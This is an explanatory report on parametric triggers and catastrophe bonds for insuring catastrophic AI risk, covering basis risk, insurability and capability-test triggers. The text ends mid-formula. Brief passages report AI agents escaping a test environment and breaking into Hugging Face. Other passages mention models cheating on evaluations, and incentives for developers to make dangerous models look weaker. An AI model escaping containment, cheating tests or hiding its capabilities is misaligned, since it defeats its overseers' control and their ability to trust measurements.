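# Parametric and Hybrid Triggers for Catastrophic AI Insurance

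## What a parametric trigger is and why it is proposed for AI catastrophes

Parametric insurance pays an agreed sum when a specified measurement reaches an agreed threshold, and the buyer does not have to prove a loss. NAIC's *Parametric Disaster Insurance* (2023), a briefing from the association of US state insurance regulators, gives the example of a policy that pays $100,000 if an earthquake of magnitude 5.0 or greater occurs, regardless of damage to the policyholder's house. Caribbean governments have pooled hurricane and earthquake risk through a parametric fund since 2007. Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), developed a product that pays Hong Kong businesses a fixed sum when a typhoon warning of signal 8 or higher is issued.

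Some researchers and insurance practitioners now propose similar contracts for AI catastrophes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes in that category chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over an AI system. Other proposals also cover slower harms such as mass unemployment. The proposed measurements include scores on AI capability tests, labour-market figures and indices of how concentrated AI development is.

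### Four kinds of trigger

Most insurance is indemnity cover, which repays a loss after the policyholder has proved and measured it. The policyholder reports the damage, and an adjuster checks that a covered cause produced it and puts a value on it. The adjuster then subtracts the deductible and approves payment up to the limit, the most the contract can pay. If the two sides disagree about the cause or the amount, a court may have to decide. According to NAIC, payment takes months or years, compared with weeks for a parametric contract.

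Hurricane insurance is an example of how the alternatives differ. Suppose an insurer covers many houses along one stretch of the Florida coast and wants $100 million of protection for itself. It can buy that protection on four sets of terms.

With an indemnity trigger, the contract repays the insurer's own hurricane losses above $200 million, the attachment point. It pays the full $100 million limit once losses reach $300 million, the exhaustion point.

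An industry-loss trigger, which some authors call "index-based", depends on the total losses of all insurers rather than the insurer's own losses. The contract pays $100 million if the storm costs insurers more than $20 billion in total, according to an independent firm that collects figures from across the market.

A parametric trigger makes an insurance contract pay out when a measurement of an event meets an agreed threshold, regardless of the losses. For example, a contract might pay $100 million if the US National Hurricane Center records sustained winds of at least 130 miles an hour as a storm crosses a named stretch of coast.

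A hybrid trigger makes payment depend on both a measurement and an impact assessment, meaning a finding by a court, an official or an expert panel that damage of a stated kind and size has occurred. For example, the insurer might receive $40 million on the wind reading alone, and the other $60 million if an independent assessor finds that the insurer's losses passed $200 million. NAIC describes a similar policy that pays a sum immediately on the measurement, followed by ordinary claims adjustment.

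Four imaginary storms, all crossing the named coast, produce these payouts:

| Storm | Insurer's own loss | Loss to all insurers | Indemnity pays | Industry-loss pays | Parametric pays | Hybrid pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mph, strikes the insurer's main city | $400m | $50bn | $100m | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| 115 mph, stalls and floods that city | $280m | $15bn | $80m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
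| 140 mph, crosses empty marshland | $30m | $5bn | $0 | $0 | $100m | $40m |
| 140 mph, strikes a city where the insurer has few policies | $150m | $40bn | $0 | $100m | $100m | $40m |

### Basis risk

Basis risk is the chance that the payout doesn't match the actual loss. In the flood, the insurer has $80 million of losses above its attachment point and the parametric contract pays nothing, which is a missed payout. On the marshland, the contract pays $100 million although the insurer has suffered no loss of the kind it wanted to cover, which is a false payout. A missed payout leaves the buyer without money when it needs it most. False payouts also hurt the buyer, because the seller has to include them in the price of the contract. The hybrid contract in the table reduces the false payouts but doesn't help with the missed one, because it still pays nothing unless the wind reading meets the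 trigger.

Malawi's drought insurance did not initially pay out after the drought of 2015–16. The country had bought cover from African Risk Capacity, a pool of African Union states that relies on satellite weather surveillance. According to NAIC, many farmers had switched to a crop with a shorter growing cycle, which was more exposed to the drought than the crop assumed in the model, so the model's estimate of losses was too low to trigger payment. Malawi was paid only after an investigation and a recalibration. The assumed link between weather and damage was out of date. This is a worrying precedent for AI, because the link between a test score and real harm is much less settled than the link between rain and maize, and the technology changes faster than farming does.

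Designers can make one kind of error less likely by accepting more of the other. For example, a buyer who mainly fears missed payouts can pay a higher premium for a contract that is more likely to overpay. The contract also names an independent party to verify the measurement, usually a government agency for natural disasters. It often names a backup too, because the event itself can disable the first source, as when an earthquake damages the sensors that should record it. In a catastrophe bond, the calculation agent reads the measurement and declares whether the trigger has been met.

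Whether policyholders must prove a loss also depends on local law. Few jurisdictions have rules written for parametric insurance, though Puerto Rico adopted some in 2020 for policies sold to individuals. The NAIC notes that policyholders in parts of India and South Africa must still show that a loss has occurred, which slows payment.

### How a catastrophe bond works

An ordinary insurer promises to pay claims out of its own capital, whereas a catastrophe bond raises the money from investors before any disaster happens. Investors buy the bond and earn interest, but they may lose part or all of their investment if a defined disaster occurs (Singh, *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*).

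Suppose the Florida insurer, called the sponsor because it is buying the protection, chooses this route. It arranges for a special-purpose company, a separate legal entity with no other business, to sell $100 million of notes to investors. The company puts the $100 million in a collateral account, in safe and easily sold assets such as Treasury bills, and signs a contract promising the money to the sponsor if the trigger fires. The money should then stay in place even if the sponsor goes bankrupt or the investors change their minds.

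Each year the sponsor pays a premium to the company, which pays investors a coupon made up of that premium and the interest on the collateral. In early 2026 investors were getting roughly 6.5 percentage points above the US Treasury rate, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking*. With that spread as the premium, the Florida insurer would pay about $6.5 million a year. The calculation agent checks the reading against the contract if a hurricane strikes. If the trigger fires, the sponsor receives collateral and the investors lose that amount. If the trigger has not fired by the end of the bond's term, typically around three years, the company returns the investors' money and winds up.

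Market listings name a catastrophe bond's issuer and sponsor separately. For example, Artemis' *catastrophe bond ils market report q4 2025* (2026) lists a $150 million bond for cyber risks with East Lane Re VII Ltd. as issuer and the insurer Chubb as sponsor. A catastrophe bond can use any of the four kinds of trigger, not just a parametric one. It can never pay more than its collateral, however bad the event.

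### Why AI catastrophes fit indemnity cover badly

Insurance scholars have a standard checklist for whether a risk is insurable, which goes back to work by Baruch Berliner in 1982. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense it to six criteria:

- losses happen by chance;
- insurers can estimate how likely and how severe they are;
- one policyholder's loss is independent of another's;
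- the largest possible loss has a bound;
- buyer and seller can agree on a premium;
- the insured does not cause the loss on purpose or grow careless because someone else will pay, the problem that insurers call moral hazard.

AI catastrophes strain most of these at once.

The most obvious difficulty is estimating losses, because no AI catastrophe has yet left a loss record. The record is thin even for smaller failures. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen used four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits in his 2026 study *Understanding AI risk*. Reported cases grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year depending on the database, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Eling warns against reading those rates as actuarial loss estimates, since they also reflect wider adoption, reporting habits and changes in what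 the databases cover. In his view, operational errors with clear causes and limited losses look insurable under careful wording, while failures that strike many organisations at once, losses with unclear responsibility, and extreme scenarios with little history look much harder to insure.

Waiting for better data may not help. Insurers usually start by selling a little cover, then expand as they learn from the claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this fails for frontier AI, because the length of task that AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, so any model built on past claims will lag behind the systems in use. They propose that underwriters use performance tests instead of claims history. This seems workable for pricing a customer-service agent's mistakes, which testers can provoke and count, but less obviously so for a catastrophe that nobody can safely stage.

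Causation is the next obstacle. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British disputes law firm Stewarts, examines how insurance policies would apply to the incident. The victim has reasonable prospects of cover, because typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever the intruder is. The operator of the agents has weaker prospects. Its own cyber policy may pay only if the facts fit the policy's definition of "system failure", and its professional liability policy generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the operator, which a claimant has to establish. The victim and the developer were both known in this case, but after a biological attack, lawyers could spend years arguing over whether a model supplied the decisive help,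 and which model it was.

Policy wording also causes disputes. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* points out that some exclusions remove claims "for" a given AI exposure, while others remove anything "arising out of" AI output, which is a much broader phrase. Some AI-specific policies cover only a model listed in advance and used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the policyholder cannot explain.

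AI claims are not independent, because so many businesses rent the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about ten a year and will very rarely see more than twenty. If every claim would come from a fault in one shared model, the insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and $1 billion in the other. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times, as relayed in AI Central's *The coverage gap*, that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but cannot price an upstream model failure that sets off thousands of claims together. This is the only frontier problem Leung and colleagues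 examine that they consider new to insurance.

Moral hazard is hard to police because insurers know too little about their clients' AI systems. They cannot see which models their clients run, for what purpose, or whether their claimed safety controls exist, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

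Insurers may also lack the capital to cover an AI catastrophe. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In the filing, Anthropic warns that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover the exposure, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also calls the market for AI-specific cover "nascent and evolving", as National Law Review reports, and says that some cover may be unobtainable on reasonable terms or at all. Companies write such passages to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, which gives them reason to list too many risks, so the statement doesn't measure the industry's capital. Still, Anthropic is a likely buyer of this insurance,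 and its account agrees with what sellers say.

The damage could extend beyond the insured losses. Trout and colleagues suggest that in the worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Their precedent is the terrorism insurance market, whose collapse after the attacks of 11 September 2001 froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the argument.

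### What is on the market in late 2026

Insurers are both adding and removing AI cover. By mid-2026, state filings held 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, according to Bloomberg Law. There is also a small market for cover that expressly names AI. In September, Beazley extended its cyber policies to alleged regulatory breaches through the use of AI and to income lost when a company has to shut down an AI system (Business Quarter, *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures*, 2026). CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy the same month (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026). Cowbell has announced a separate AI liability policy for small and medium-sized American firms from 1 January 2027, which covers, among other things, agents that exceed their authority (National Law Review, *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow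 as AI Agents Create New Risks*).

The available insurance cover is small relative to the potential losses. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. OpenAI had secured perhaps $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025, though Semafor noted that the figure was in dispute. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of liability cover, but that it doesn't exist.

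Munich Re's aiSure product differs from the contracts that this literature proposes. Since 2018 it has insured against model drift, in which a system's performance decays as real data depart from the data it was trained on. It guarantees one product's performance and pays when that performance declines, whereas a catastrophe trigger on capability would pay when AI systems in general advance past a point that the parties regard as dangerous. The parametric AI triggers that some insurers are trying out, according to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), also differ from the proposed contracts. They pay a preset amount when a specific AI failure occurs, to simplify a client's claim.

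No catastrophic cover publicly on sale in late 2026 pays out based on AI capability, unemployment or the concentration of AI development. Leung and colleagues catalogued 14 products and endorsements that expressly cover AI, and found that they focus on performance and drift, hallucination and liability, intellectual property, autonomous systems, and deepfakes. They used public materials current to May 2026, so they could have missed privately negotiated contracts.

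Among existing catastrophe bonds, those covering cyber risk come closest to insuring against AI catastrophes. In July 2026, the investment manager Man Group judged that cyber bonds already on the market should withstand the turbulence around Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, because they cover single events and start paying only at very high losses, as Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* reported. The catastrophe bonds planned for AI data centres are less relevant. They would mainly cover earthquakes and hurricanes, Singh reports, so they would insure the buildings rather than cover harm the models cause to the public.

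### What a parametric trigger would and would not fix

Leung and colleagues suggest asking which insurability criteria a new structure relaxes. A parametric trigger relaxes several. The seller can pay without waiting for a court to decide which model caused which harm, and it knows its largest possible loss when it signs. It still has to estimate the chance that the measurement crosses the threshold, but not how much damage would follow, which is harder to estimate. Some of the proposed measurements, especially unemployment, also have decades of historical data. NAIC adds that standard terms make the risk easier to pass to capital markets, and Eling expects capital-market tools to matter more as the field develops.

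Fast payment is also useful. A study by the modelling firm RMS for the British government, cited by NAIC, concluded that parametric payments after natural disasters can be 3.5 times as effective as delayed aid, because early money stops losses from growing. The ratio may not carry over to AI, though it would plausibly hold for a hospital system knocked offline and is less likely to hold for a slow collapse in employment.

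The argument that parametric triggers limit moral hazard is weaker for AI than for hurricanes. A hurricane policyholder still has every reason to board up the windows, because the payout is the same either way. Nor can anyone push the wind speed past 130 miles an hour to trigger the payout. But if the trigger is a model's score on a test, the AI developer can influence it.

A parametric trigger also does not reduce the correlation between losses. All contracts tied to the same measurement pay out on the same day, so sellers cannot count on only a few customers collecting at once. The full payout has to be funded in advance, which is why proposals for AI so often pair the trigger with a catastrophe bond. Artemis put the outstanding catastrophe bond market at $67.6 billion in late November 2026, after $22 billion of new issues that year. Aon's wider count, which includes other insurance-linked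 investments, reached a record $136 billion in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Hedge fund money is reshaping a 180-year-old insurance model*. Most of that money already covers storms and earthquakes, and the $100 billion of direct damage in Trout and colleagues' scenario would exceed the entire catastrophe bond market.

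## Deciding which loss is covered and who is paid

Nobody can tell whether a trigger works until the parties have stated the loss they want to cover. Suppose a contract pays $100 million when an AI agent first completes, unaided, software tasks that take a skilled engineer a month. An agent does so, no cyberattack follows, and within a year half the junior programmers in the city have lost their jobs. The payout is false if the parties wanted cover against cyberattacks, but correct if they wanted cover against unemployment among programmers.

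Proposals for catastrophic AI cover address at least three kinds of loss: sudden damage, gradual loss of income, and loss of human control on a scale that no payment could repair.

### Three kinds of loss

Sudden physical or cyber damage has a date and a place, as when an AI-assisted attack shuts down a power grid or wipes a hospital's records. The US Treasury already describes such losses in advance, in a yearly terrorism insurance exercise that Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want to copy for AI. The Treasury publishes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate how much of the loss would fall on them and how much on the federal government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a fuel-laden cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that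 cloud service returns within 168 hours. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated total loss exceeded $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI disaster could set off others and cause losses beyond those described in any single scenario.

Even with a sudden event, the parties have to decide which of the resulting losses the contract covers. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars. Deaths account for $14 billion of that and destroyed property for $42 billion. Most of the rest came from lost economic output, as frightened consumers changed their behaviour. A contract covering destroyed property would need a very different limit from one covering lost output.

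Slow loss of income has no such date. If AI systems replace workers across many occupations, employers may act lawfully throughout, and an adjuster has nothing to inspect. Workers lose wages for months or years, while governments collect less tax and pay more in benefits.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their operators do not want and nobody can stop them. Small cases belong in the same category as sudden damage. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, caused harm that money could largely repair. The most extreme cases are the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Governments usually step in when a company cannot pay, but *Insuring Uninsurable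 Risks from AI* (2024) points out that they too are "judgment-proof" against existential risks, meaning they would lack the assets to pay what they owed.

### Who could receive the money, and when

| Loss | Possible recipients | When they need the money |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden physical or cyber damage | Victims | Within days or weeks |
| | Developers facing claims | When a court rules or the parties settle, often years later |
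| | Governments | At once for emergency relief, then over years of rebuilding |
| Slow loss of income | Workers | From the first missed pay cheque, then every month |
| | Governments | Over several budget years |
| Extreme loss of control | A public body working on prevention | Before the event |

A hospital needs a payout quickly because it has to pay wages while its systems are down, but a developer can wait because it owes nothing until someone wins a judgment against it or it agrees to settle. A lump sum suits the hospital better than it suits a laid-off worker, who may need support for an unknown number of years.

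Victims of sudden damage may have no other insurance. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April 2026 that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

Full compensation is out of reach for the largest disasters. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that direct health-related losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone. The entire catastrophe bond market would cover less than 1% of that. After an engineered pandemic, the available money would probably do more good if a health agency spent it on vaccines than if it were divided among hundreds of millions of victims.

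Sovereign catastrophe bonds are a precedent for paying a government. According to the Climate and Community Institute, the investors' principal goes to the issuing government for reconstruction after a qualifying disaster. The US government also has its own exposure to cover, because it has promised to pay most of the insured losses from a terrorist attack above a certain threshold.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI developers

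In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that frontier AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. Daniel Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, and Gabriel Weil is a law professor.

Reti and Weil propose a catastrophe bond that is ordinary except for its coupon. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that rises or falls with its score on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent rating of its safety practices. The index would work like a credit rating, and could draw on the methods of testing organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to publish risk figures and let in outside auditors. Regulators could also make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's licence, as they do with liability cover for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. Reti and Weil expect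 a small start, with at most $500 million of collateral.

They consider three triggers:

- **Court-awarded damages.** The bond pays once a court has ordered the developer to compensate someone. This is accurate but slow, so victims wait and investors don't know whether they will get their money back.
- **A measurable event.** Their example is an AI system that gains access, on its own, to resources above a set threshold. Payment is fast, but somebody has to find an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe.
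- **Industry-wide losses.** This is an industry-loss trigger that counts losses attributed to AI. Nobody has to prove which company was responsible, but developers share the cost of one another's failures, which weakens each one's reason to be careful.

They also suggest combining these, for instance by holding the money in escrow until a court confirms liability.

The choice of trigger depends on the kind of loss. A court trigger can work for sudden damage with an identifiable defendant, but a worker whose employer lawfully replaces her with software has no legal claim. An industry-wide loss total depends on who compiles it. If it adds up insurance claims, it will miss losses that insurers have excluded from their policies, and could stay low after a very destructive event. Only a trigger based on a measurable event could pay for a slow loss of income, or pay out before an extreme loss of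 control.

The kind of loss also affects who would want to buy the bond. Reti and Weil note that an AI disaster would probably lower AI companies' share prices, so investors would lose on the bond at an especially bad time. They suggest that investors protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. With a bond against mass unemployment, investors might instead protect themselves by owning AI shares, because automation that displaces workers could well raise AI companies' profits. Investors who already own those shares would then be natural buyers.

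Reti and Weil are less clear about who gets the money. They write that the collateral would "fund payouts" and worry about leaving victims uncompensated, but they also count cover for AI companies among the benefits. If the developer receives the money to meet claims against it, victims have to establish those claims first, whereas paying victims directly requires someone to identify them and divide the sum.

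### Letting each developer write its own trigger

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose "AI risk bonds", which pay victims directly from money held in escrow. They leave each developer to define its own trigger before selling the bond, because even developers cannot foresee everything their systems might do, and a regulator's fixed list would soon be out of date. They focus on the "rogue" behaviour of present systems, such as following the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose, rather than on existential risk.

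Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to act as a check on developers by demanding a higher return or refusing to buy if a trigger is too lenient, too narrow or too vague.

They support the proposal with a small economic model. Let Z be the effect of an AI system on the world, positive if it does good and negative if it does harm. Investors believe that Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with mean μ and spread s. The trigger is a negative number τ, and investors lose all their money if Z is at or below τ. They put the chance of that at

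p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

If the trigger does not fire, investors receive R for each dollar invested. A safe asset would have paid them r for certain. The model represents their dislike of risk by giving wealth w a value of 1 − e^(−aw), where a higher a means a stronger dislike. Money moves between the two assets until they are equally attractive:

1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)).

Solving for R gives the return that the developer has to offer:

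R = (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) / (e^(−ar) − p)].

If p reaches e^(−ar), no return is high enough to sell the bond. Otherwise, R falls when μ rises, so a developer with a more beneficial system pays less. If the trigger lies below the mean, R also falls when s shrinks, so a developer gains by making its system easier to understand.

The chance of a payout and the return investors want both depend heavily on s. Suppose a is 1, the safe return is 4%, μ is zero and τ is −3.9. If s is 1, the chance of a payout is about 2% and investors want a return of about 8%. If s is 2, the chance is about 12% and they want about 34%. Two investors could therefore agree on the system's average effect and on the wording of the trigger, yet one could think a payout six times as likely as the other does, and no loss record exists to show which of them is right.

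Investors would have to judge a trigger that, by the proposal's own reasoning, outsiders could not have specified in advance. Papyshev and colleagues say investors would rely on accredited auditors, as bond investors rely on credit-rating agencies. The auditors would certify that the developer manages its risks by the best current methods, but would not predict what a system will do. The model's values for μ and s are forecasts, so this certificate would not provide them. Unlike AI auditors, credit-rating agencies can also compare their past ratings with decades of defaults.

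Trout and colleagues are sceptical of catastrophe bonds for a related reason. Developers know far more about their systems than investors do, so somebody still has to do a costly assessment before a bond can be sold. They conclude that the bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. They put the bonds' share of the cyber insurance market at about 0.5%.

The proposal still has some merit, because judging one written trigger is easier than listing every possible disaster. An investor can check whether the wording includes a public measurement, a threshold and a deadline, and can refuse to buy if it doesn't. So the market would probably penalise vague triggers.

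The bond market would not penalise narrow triggers. In the model, a developer that lowers the trigger threshold τ makes a payout less likely, and investors then accept a lower return, so the cheapest bond is one that never pays. Investors lose money when the trigger fires, which gives them a reason to look for false payouts but not for missed ones. In an ordinary hurricane bond, the sponsor looks for missed payouts because it would have to cover the loss itself. In an AI risk bond, the developer pays the coupon, but the victims would bear the loss from a missed payout, and they take no part in negotiating the bond.

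This problem also does not appear in the model, because the model assumes that the trigger measures the harm itself. A real contract has to use something observable in place of Z, and that substitution creates basis risk. A regulator, or a trustee acting for the likely victims, would therefore probably have to approve the trigger before the sale.

### Catastrophes that nobody could pay for

Some readers of AI Frontiers, the online magazine that published Reti and Weil's proposal, thought the proposal missed the point. One wrote that in the disasters that worry people most, "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry." Another raised cases that the wording would have more trouble handling, such as an AI system that controls money held in a human's name, tricks a person into helping it, or acts together with systems from other developers.

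The article itself contains a reply to the broader objection, since Reti and Weil describe making disasters less likely as "equally if not more important" than paying for them. A developer pays its coupon every year, while courts and markets still work, so a surcharge for poor safety can change its behaviour even if nobody could collect after the worst outcome.

This reply is only partly convincing. Investors have no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because extinction would also make the Treasury bills they could have bought instead worthless. They would accept the same return whether they put the risk at 1% or at 10%. The surcharge could still reflect that risk, but only if whoever compiles the index gives weight to precautions against it. The incentive to prevent extinction would then come from their judgement rather than the market price.

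A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, describes Weil's proposal to make developers pay earlier through the courts. Under this proposal, courts would impose punitive damages after a "near miss", a smaller accident that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, because a judgment after the catastrophe itself would be unenforceable. In a later blog post for the institute, Weil accepts that this fails if the worst risks are not preceded by near misses.

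A parametric contract could apply the same idea by paying out on a near miss, and it would have the same weakness. A trigger based on a capability test depends less on such warnings, because testers can measure a dangerous ability before anyone has used it. At that point no one has suffered a loss, so the money would have to pay for prevention, such as securing power grids or stockpiling protective equipment.

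### The danger of paying the developer

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that moral hazard grows with the amount of cover. A parametric contract can even make the event profitable for the policyholder. If the contract pays a fixed sum k and the actual loss is Y, the policyholder gains k − Y whenever k exceeds Y, as *When Indemnity Insurance Fails* (2025) points out. Its example is an Australian cyclone policy, popular with banana farmers in Queensland, that pays according to official wind readings, so a farmer whose plants survive still keeps the payout.

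Unlike the farmer, an AI developer can cause the event that triggers its payout. Suppose a contract pays a developer $500 million if its new model scores above a threshold on a test of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer chooses the training data and how long to train the model. Suppose it could also keep the model below the threshold by spending $50 million on precautions. If it skips them, it saves $50 million and collects $500 million, even though Y may be zero because nobody has yet used the model to hurt anyone. *When Indemnity Insurance Fails* treats overpayment as a lesser problem for catastrophic risks, but that does not hold for a trigger that fires before any damage.

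A sensible seller would anticipate this and charge nearly $500 million, which would make the contract useless. The usual remedies don't fit well either. Trout lists deductibles, risk-based premiums, monitoring, and refusing claims when a policyholder has broken the terms. Refusing claims requires an investigation before payment, which would give up the speed of a parametric trigger.

Paying victims, workers or a public fund removes the windfall, but the bond still works as liability insurance for the developer if every dollar that victims receive from it reduces what the developer owes them. Trout observes that moral hazard is typically greater when insurance covers harm to other people than when it covers the policyholder's own losses. A person with fire insurance still doesn't want to be in a burning house, whereas a company whose insurer pays the victims may have little else to lose.

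The contract should therefore leave the developer's liability intact. A public fund could pay victims quickly, take over their legal claims up to the amount paid, and then sue the developer. It could use any money it recovered to pay victims of the next disaster. The developer would gain nothing from the payout and would still face the lawsuit, as well as a higher coupon on any later bond.

Another advantage of a public fund is that it can negotiate the trigger. The fund would face victims' demands after a missed payout, so it has an incentive to avoid one, which investors and developers lack in the AI risk bond.

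Developers could still finance the fund. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme of shared residual liability, in which other AI companies cover the damages that a failed developer cannot pay. Each company's share would depend on its risk, which a formula could estimate from its computing power and AI revenue, much as the US deposit insurer assesses banks. The fund could set its charges in the same way. American nuclear law already divides losses between private and public money. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both. Drawing on that system, Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that lawmakers should assign clear liability for AI catastrophes and make insurance compulsory.

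Some moral hazard would remain. A government that expects a payout may spend less on preparing for a disaster. Workers pose less of a problem if the trigger is a national statistic, since no single worker can raise the unemployment rate by quitting. If a high score costs the developer money instead of earning it money, the developer has a reason to make a dangerous model look weaker than it is.

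## Writing a trigger on AI capability tests

A capability test measures what an AI system can do, not whether it has caused a loss. Suppose a model passes a test of breaking into hospital networks. If there is a 10% chance that somebody uses it to attack a hospital within a year, a 20% chance that the attack gets through, and a 50% chance that the damage is large enough for the contract to cover, the chance of a covered loss is 1%. A one-year contract that paid on the test score alone would then have a 99% chance of paying out without a covered loss.

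*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three measures on which a regulator or developer could set a limit. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, and the EU's AI Act uses it, but it is a poor guide to danger. A direct estimate of risk is the best guide in principle. American aviation rules cap the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour, but estimates of AI risk are still far too unreliable for a limit like this. Capability is a better guide than computing power and easier to measure than risk. The paper therefore recommends that developers decide how much risk is acceptable, trace the steps from ability to harm to find the capability level at which risk would exceed that limit, and rely mainly on that level in their decisions.

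Insurers could choose a trigger in the same way, but acting too early does more harm in insurance than with the safety measures Koessler and colleagues discuss. A developer that adds safeguards too early loses some time and money, while a contract that pays out its $100 million too early leaves nothing for the disaster.

### Four uses of a capability threshold

Crossing a threshold doesn't have to release the whole payout. For example, a $100 million contract against AI-assisted cyberattacks, with a premium of $6.5 million a year, could pay less than the full amount when a test score crosses the agreed threshold.

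| Use of the threshold | What happens at the crossing | Cost of a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | The seller pays $100m | Up to $100m |
| Higher premium | The premium rises to $10m a year | $3.5m a year until someone corrects it |
| More collateral | The buyer has 90 days to arrange another $100m of cover | About $6.5m a year for cover it did not need |
| One condition among several | Nothing, unless an assessor also finds covered damage | Up to $100m, but only if a disaster occurs |

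An immediate payout suits a buyer that would spend the money on prevention, but it is hard to sell as insurance because AI agents may be almost certain to cross the threshold. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double nine times during a three-year bond, a 512-fold increase. If agents can complete two-hour tasks at the start, they would be able to complete tasks of about six working months by the end. A seller who believed in that trend would charge nearly the full limit for any threshold that today's tests can measure. A seller who doubted it would charge less, and the contract would then mostly be a bet on when agents cross the threshold.

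Using a test result to raise the premium does the least harm if the result is wrong, because the increase can be reversed after the next test. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to rely on performance tests and recommend repeating them while the policy runs. They compare the tests to penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own network. They would also adjust the price for the safeguards around each system. This adjustment matters because, they say, agents' capabilities are growing faster than their reliability, so an underwriter can't judge the risk from a capability score alone.

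A catastrophe bond's limit stays the same while the possible damage grows, and more collateral would help with this weakness. Investors pay for their notes at the start, so any addition has to come from new notes or a deposit by the sponsor, but investors may refuse to buy new notes just after a test has shown that the danger has increased. The sponsor could pay some investors in advance for a binding promise to buy, though the contract would still have to state what happens if they default.

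A capability threshold can prevent false payouts when it is one of several conditions, because nobody is paid until damage has occurred. It can also cause missed payouts, since attackers might use an untested model or combine several weaker ones. If the assessor already has to find that AI played a decisive part in the attack, also requiring a test score adds very little beyond another ground for denying the claim.

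### What the clause has to fix

A clause that fires when "an AI system reaches a 24-hour time horizon" leaves almost everything open. The time horizon comes from METR, and the parties could write the missing terms like this:

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Test version | METR's Time Horizon 1.1, with the analysis code as it stood on the day of signing |
| Task set | The 228 tasks in that version |
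| Success rate | 50% |
| Scoring rule | An attempt in which the model cheats counts as a failure |
| Statistic | The central estimate, rather than either end of the confidence interval |
| Tools | The best result from three named agent set-ups |
| Spending | Up to $5,000 of computing per attempt |
| Models | Any model that a listed developer runs, released or not |
| Tester | METR, or a named substitute if METR declines |
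| Date of reading | The day on which the last test run ends |
| Replacement | A named successor test, if this one can no longer give a valid reading |

Results from 2026 show that even one detail that looks like a technicality can determine whether the buyer gets $100 million or nothing.

### A trigger at a 24-hour time horizon

To measure a time horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to complete most of the tasks and records how long they take. For the rest it relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task. Finally it fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write that curve is

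P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

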